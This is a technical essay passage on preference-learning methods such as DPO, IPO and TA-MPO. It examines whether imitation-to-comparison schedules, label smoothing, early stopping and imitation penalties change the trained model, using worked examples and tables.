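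BSO also gives the clearest evidence of how sensitive training is to the choice of generator. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, λ = 0.2 worked best, 0.3 and 0.5 were somewhat worse, and both safety and helpfulness collapsed at 0.6 and 1.0. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to too much emphasis on pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

The formula makes that emphasis extreme. The best setting of C was 30, which multiplies R by e³⁰ for these pairs. At λ = 0.2 and a margin of zero, such a pair has about 10¹⁵ times the weight of a pair in which both responses are safe. A limit on the size of the gradient presumably keeps training stable, but the update would still point almost entirely towards the safety pairs. Raising λ from 0.2 to 1 during training could therefore ruin the model, even though the ideal policy would not change.

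## Whether the path of regularisation changes the trained model

Two training runs that end on the same loss function have the same ideal policy, so if both reach it, their earlier loss functions made no difference to the trained model. This is a serious objection to schedules in general. Moving from imitation to comparison is a good test of the objection because that schedule amounts to a penalty whose weight decreases during training.

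### Imitation as a fading penalty

In TA-MPO, Alfano and colleagues weight the imitation term by 1 − a and the comparison term by a, and raise a during training. Dividing the loss by a gives

comparison term + [(1 − a)/a] · imitation term

The comparison term now has a constant weight, and the imitation term penalises policies that make the chosen responses improbable. For the sigmoid schedule, the penalty's coefficient is e^(−20(t − 0.75)), where t is the fraction of training completed.

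| Schedule | t = 0 | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Infinite | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Quadratic | Infinite | 15 | 3 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 3.3 million | 22,000 | 148 | 1 | 0.007 |

Dividing by a also multiplies every gradient by 1/a, which is 3.3 million at the start of the sigmoid schedule. With plain gradient descent, the learning rate must then be multiplied by a to keep the steps the same. So the sigmoid schedule is equivalent to a fading penalty combined with a learning rate that starts near zero and rises.

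### The endpoint argument

The objection assumes that the final loss has a single best policy and that training reaches it. If both assumptions hold, the earlier losses do not affect the trained model.

Each premise holds in some settings. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's loss has a single best policy if the comparisons can include every response that the reference policy can produce. The loss is then quadratic in the logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. It is flat only in the direction that adds the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the policy.

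*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) supports the other premise for DPO with log-linear policies, where training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. Under a mild condition on the data, the squared gradient norm is at least a positive constant times the gap between the current loss and its minimum, so training can't stall above the minimum. The proof keeps the weights within a fixed bound, which also ensures that a minimum exists.

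Fernando and colleagues' theorem that a later SFT stage undoes DPO also fits the objection. They regard this forgetting as a defect, but the endpoint argument predicts it.

### One pair, two starting points

Language models don't fit these settings as well. Suppose two runs train on a single preference pair with beta = 0.1. One starts with a margin of 0, and the other with a margin of 40 left by an earlier loss. For simplicity, suppose each step changes the margin by the size of the gradient.

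With 10% label smoothing, as in cDPO, the gradient Kruzhilov gives is zero when sigma(0.1 · margin) = 0.9, which corresponds to a margin of about 22. Plain DPO's gradient is not zero at any finite margin. The table shows the margins in both cases.

| Steps | Smoothed, from 0 | Smoothed, from 40 | DPO, from 0 | DPO, from 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.4 | 32.7 | 21.8 | 41.7 |
| 10,000 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
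| 100,000 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 69.0 | 69.6 |

With smoothing, the endpoint argument holds. With plain DPO, the margin keeps growing, ever more slowly, and the number of steps matters more than the starting point. The head start of 40 equals exactly 5,760 steps of training, which is how long the other run needs to reach the same point. So for a single pair, longer training can produce any effect that an earlier loss can.

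Real runs stop, though, and in Kruzhilov's simple model a pair stops moving once its gradient falls below some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, a pair that starts DPO at a margin of 0 stops at 46, while a pair that an earlier loss has taken to a margin of 60 stays at 60. With smoothing, both would stop between 21 and 23.

The same problem arises in datasets with one label per pair, where every preference looks certain. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a preference is certain, DPO's ideal prediction is infinite unless something restricts the predictions.

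Contradictory labels can still keep the margins finite. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of rewards fits all three labels, and the loss is smallest when the rewards are equal. Similar pairs with contradictory labels may not have this effect in a large model, because the model can memorise each label separately.

### Why the KL penalty doesn't settle the matter

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain why the reference penalty doesn't stop the margins from growing. If response A always beats response B, fitting the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between them. That gap outweighs the KL penalty at any finite beta, so the best policy never produces B.

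DPO can push a response's probability towards zero even when some judges prefer that response. If 80% of judges prefer A to B and three judges chosen at random label the pair, all three choose A about half the time. When they do, the DPO loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero.

IPO avoids the problem because its target margin is finite. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and A always wins, IPO's best policy gives A a probability of sigma(1/(2 · tau)), where tau is the strength of the penalty. That is 62% for tau = 1 and 99% for tau = 0.1, while DPO's best policy gives A 100% at every strength. In a small experiment with three responses and one label for each pair, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained policies with each method for 18,000 steps, using ten seeds per setting. When the labels formed a consistent ranking, the DPO policy learned to always choose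 the top response, however strong the penalty, while the IPO policy stayed close to the reference when the penalty was strong.

They suggest that full RLHF suffers less from this because its reward model underfits and never reaches the infinite rewards needed to fit preferences that are certain. They mention early stopping as a partial remedy for DPO. So a DPO policy stays near its reference in practice partly because training stops before it converges, whereas the endpoint argument assumes convergence.

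### Responses that nobody compared

A finite margin still doesn't determine the whole policy. Suppose a model can give only three answers to the egg question: ten minutes, three minutes or an hour. The data compare only the first two, and 75% of the labels favour ten minutes. With beta = 1 and a reference policy that gives all three answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the model favours ten minutes over three by 3:1.

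One run uses only the comparison term. The other first imitates the chosen answers until "an hour" has a probability of 5%, then switches to comparison. If training can adjust each answer's logit separately, the runs end like this:

| Run | Ten minutes | Three minutes | An hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison only | 52% | 17% | 30% |
| Imitation, then comparison | 71% | 24% | 5% |

Both policies fit the preferences perfectly, and further training on comparisons would change neither. The comparison term doesn't affect the logit of "an hour", so the difference left by imitation is permanent. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make the general point with a similar three-response example, in which infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

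In language modelling, the comparisons normally leave some answers unjudged. A real model's answers share weights, so training on the comparisons also changes the probabilities of the unjudged answers, but the labels don't determine what those probabilities should be.

The path can therefore matter even when the final loss has a finite target and training reaches it. But the example doesn't require a schedule. With a constant imitation term of any positive weight, the only ideal policy is 75%, 25% and 0%, because imitation and comparison agree on that policy in this example. The sigmoid schedule also keeps a small penalty at the end, but its coefficient of 0.007 would take a long time to have much effect.

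Moving probability away from unjudged responses is not always good. Suppose the compared answers are "four minutes" and "one minute", and the only good answer, "ten minutes", was not judged. Imitation then lowers the probability of the good answer from 30% to 5%.

The final loss constrains how a model ranks responses more tightly than what it writes. Wills and colleagues use a standard result on logistic losses to bound the share of preference judgements that a policy gets right. If the loss is within 0.005 of the lowest possible, this accuracy is within √(2 × 0.005), or 10 percentage points, of the best possible, whatever path training took. They count a judgement as right if the margin favours the preferred response, which can happen even when training has made that response less probable.

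### A trace that outlasts the penalty

*Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2025) gives the clearest theory of how a temporary penalty can have a lasting effect. It analyses gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with a penalty on the weights whose strength varies over time. If the penalty and the model's parameterisation satisfy a compatibility condition, training follows a mirror map that shifts as the penalty accumulates and does not shift back when the penalty stops.

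For linear regression with more unknowns than equations, they prove that if the penalty ends and training then converges to an exact fit, that fit minimises the shifted map among all exact fits.

Suppose a model must find two positive numbers with 2x + y = 2, and represents each as the product of two weights that start at 1. Without a penalty, training converges to x = 0.61 and y = 0.78. If training instead starts with weight decay, which penalises half the sum of the squared weights, and switches it off once its strength multiplied by time reaches 2.3, it converges to x = 0.95 and y = 0.10. Both solutions satisfy the equation, but the second is closer to sparse because y is near zero.

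This result supports temporary penalties but not carefully shaped schedules, because only the total strength accumulated over time matters. A strength of 2.3 for one unit of time leads to the same answer as a strength of 0.23 for ten units. If imitation followed the same rule, a constant imitation term that ended abruptly would work as well as one that faded gradually and had the same total. Nobody has shown that imitation follows this rule, since the theorem concerns regression and an imitation term doesn't generally meet the compatibility condition.

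Jacobs and colleagues also tried switching off weight decay in larger models, which don't strictly meet their assumptions and weren't trained on preferences. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare with LoRA for 500 steps, switching weight decay off at step 200, and an image classifier on ImageNet for 300 passes, switching it off at pass 150. Test accuracy improved, and on ImageNet it was more than one percentage point higher than with constant weight decay at a similar level of sparsity.

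*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is closer to preference learning, but its theorem supports the endpoint argument. The theorem applies to a model whose weights change so little that each margin is a linear function of the change, which makes DPO equivalent to logistic regression. Under the usual assumption that some update ranks every pair as labelled, the update keeps growing, but its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction. For an update of a given length, this direction makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

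The theorem starts training at the reference policy and doesn't include an imitation phase. In the same linear model, though, training on comparisons can move the weights only in directions that change some pair's margin, so it would never undo the changes imitation had made in other directions. Those changes would become a smaller share of the total as the update grew, but only slowly. In the one-pair example, going from 10,000 steps to 100,000 adds just 23 to the margin. The theorem also relies on a linear approximation that will eventually fail, because the update grows without limit.

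### Stopping early

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that stopping gradient descent early can produce a better logistic regression model than running it indefinitely. The proof assumes that the model has more parameters than the data can determine and that the labels follow a logistic model. Under these assumptions, the model is calibrated if training stops early, meaning that its 90% predictions come true 90% of the time, but not if training runs indefinitely. Early stopping also reaches a small excess error rate with a polynomial number of examples, while methods that fit every training label need exponentially many.

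The one-pair table shows how DPO loses calibration with further training. Suppose the true preference is 90% and the only label favours the better response. Starting from a margin of 0, DPO implies a preference of 90% after 1,000 steps, 99% after 10,000 and 99.9% after 100,000. Stopping near 1,000 steps matches the true preference without label smoothing.

The theorem covers labels from honest but uncertain judges, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Labels that flip at a fixed rate generally break the theorem's assumptions, because the probability of either label then never gets close to 100%.

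The paper also bounds the difference between the path of gradient descent and the path of solutions as a penalty on the squared size of the weights shrinks. Stopping earlier is roughly like using a stronger penalty, so even training on one fixed loss acts somewhat like training with a penalty that fades over time.

A schedule can change the point in training at which the comparison term effectively stops. The sigmoid schedule gives the comparison term a quarter of the total weight, so under plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, the term gets a quarter of the training it would get at full weight. Any benefit might come from this shorter exposure rather than from the order of the two terms. Pollanen's path test has the same ambiguity because its runs differ in length.

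### Reaching a better minimum

One could also describe the move from imitation to comparison as a continuation method, as Bengio et al. did with curricula. Continuation methods start with an easier problem in the hope of avoiding poor local minima, where small changes can't improve the loss.

Continuation would gain nothing for log-linear policies, because the SFT and DPO losses are both convex in the weights, so any local minimum is a global one. It could help a full language model, whose loss isn't convex, but none of these theorems shows that starting with imitation leads to a better minimum there. A continuation method also has to change the problem slowly enough for training to stay near the changing minimum, but the sigmoid schedule divides its penalty coefficient by about 22,000 in the second half of training.

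Even without local minima, the starting point can also matter if it affects how fast each response's probability changes. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) plots DPO's gradient against the current probabilities of the two responses. The loss is more sensitive to the smaller probability. If the chosen response is ten times as probable as the rejected one, the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability is ten times as large. The paper concludes that when the rejected response is already very improbable, DPO tends to lower its probability further while barely changing that of the chosen response.

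An imitation phase changes these probabilities, so it could change the effect of a short comparison phase that follows. But the analysis assumes that training can adjust the two probabilities directly, when it actually adjusts weights that affect both. DPO also pushes the two log-probabilities with equal strength in opposite directions.

### Imitation as insurance

There is a more direct theoretical case for the imitation term itself. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from the danger that a policy will favour responses whose rewards the data say little about. They choose the policy that does best against a pessimistic reward model, one that has to fit the labels reasonably well but otherwise rates the policy as low as possible. With a KL penalty included, this problem reduces to DPO's loss plus an imitation term:

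DPO loss + eta · beta · imitation term

Here eta controls how pessimistic the reward model is. They illustrate the benefit with three responses, A, B and C, and a single label preferring A to B. A policy that gives half its probability to C, the worst of the three, could minimise DPO's loss, whereas the imitation term moves all the probability to A.

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy's true reward can fall below that of any policy the data cover well. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. The result requires that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the true reward lie between 0 and some limit R and belong to the class of reward models considered. Deriving the simple loss above from the pessimistic problem also requires that class to be compact and satisfy a form of convexity. Flipped labels violate the Bradley-Terry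 assumption, but mediocre chosen responses don't.

The guarantee is too loose to be useful in practice. With R = 5 and 60,000 pairs, the bound on the shortfall at 90% confidence is more than 80, although the shortfall can't exceed 5. The guarantee also applies only to the exact minimum of a loss with a constant imitation weight, so it doesn't cover a weight that fades to zero or a run that stops early.

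Their experiments, which also kept the weight constant, used two 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 preferred the version with the imitation term to plain DPO in 56% of comparisons for the first model and 54% for the second. With 150 comparisons per model, the standard error is about 4 points. Length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second. The second model was trained on dpo-mix-7k, one of the datasets in the TA-MPO tests.

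In the proof, the imitation weight falls as the dataset grows, not as training proceeds. The values of eta and beta both shrink roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs, so a dataset with four times as many pairs needs about a quarter of the imitation weight.
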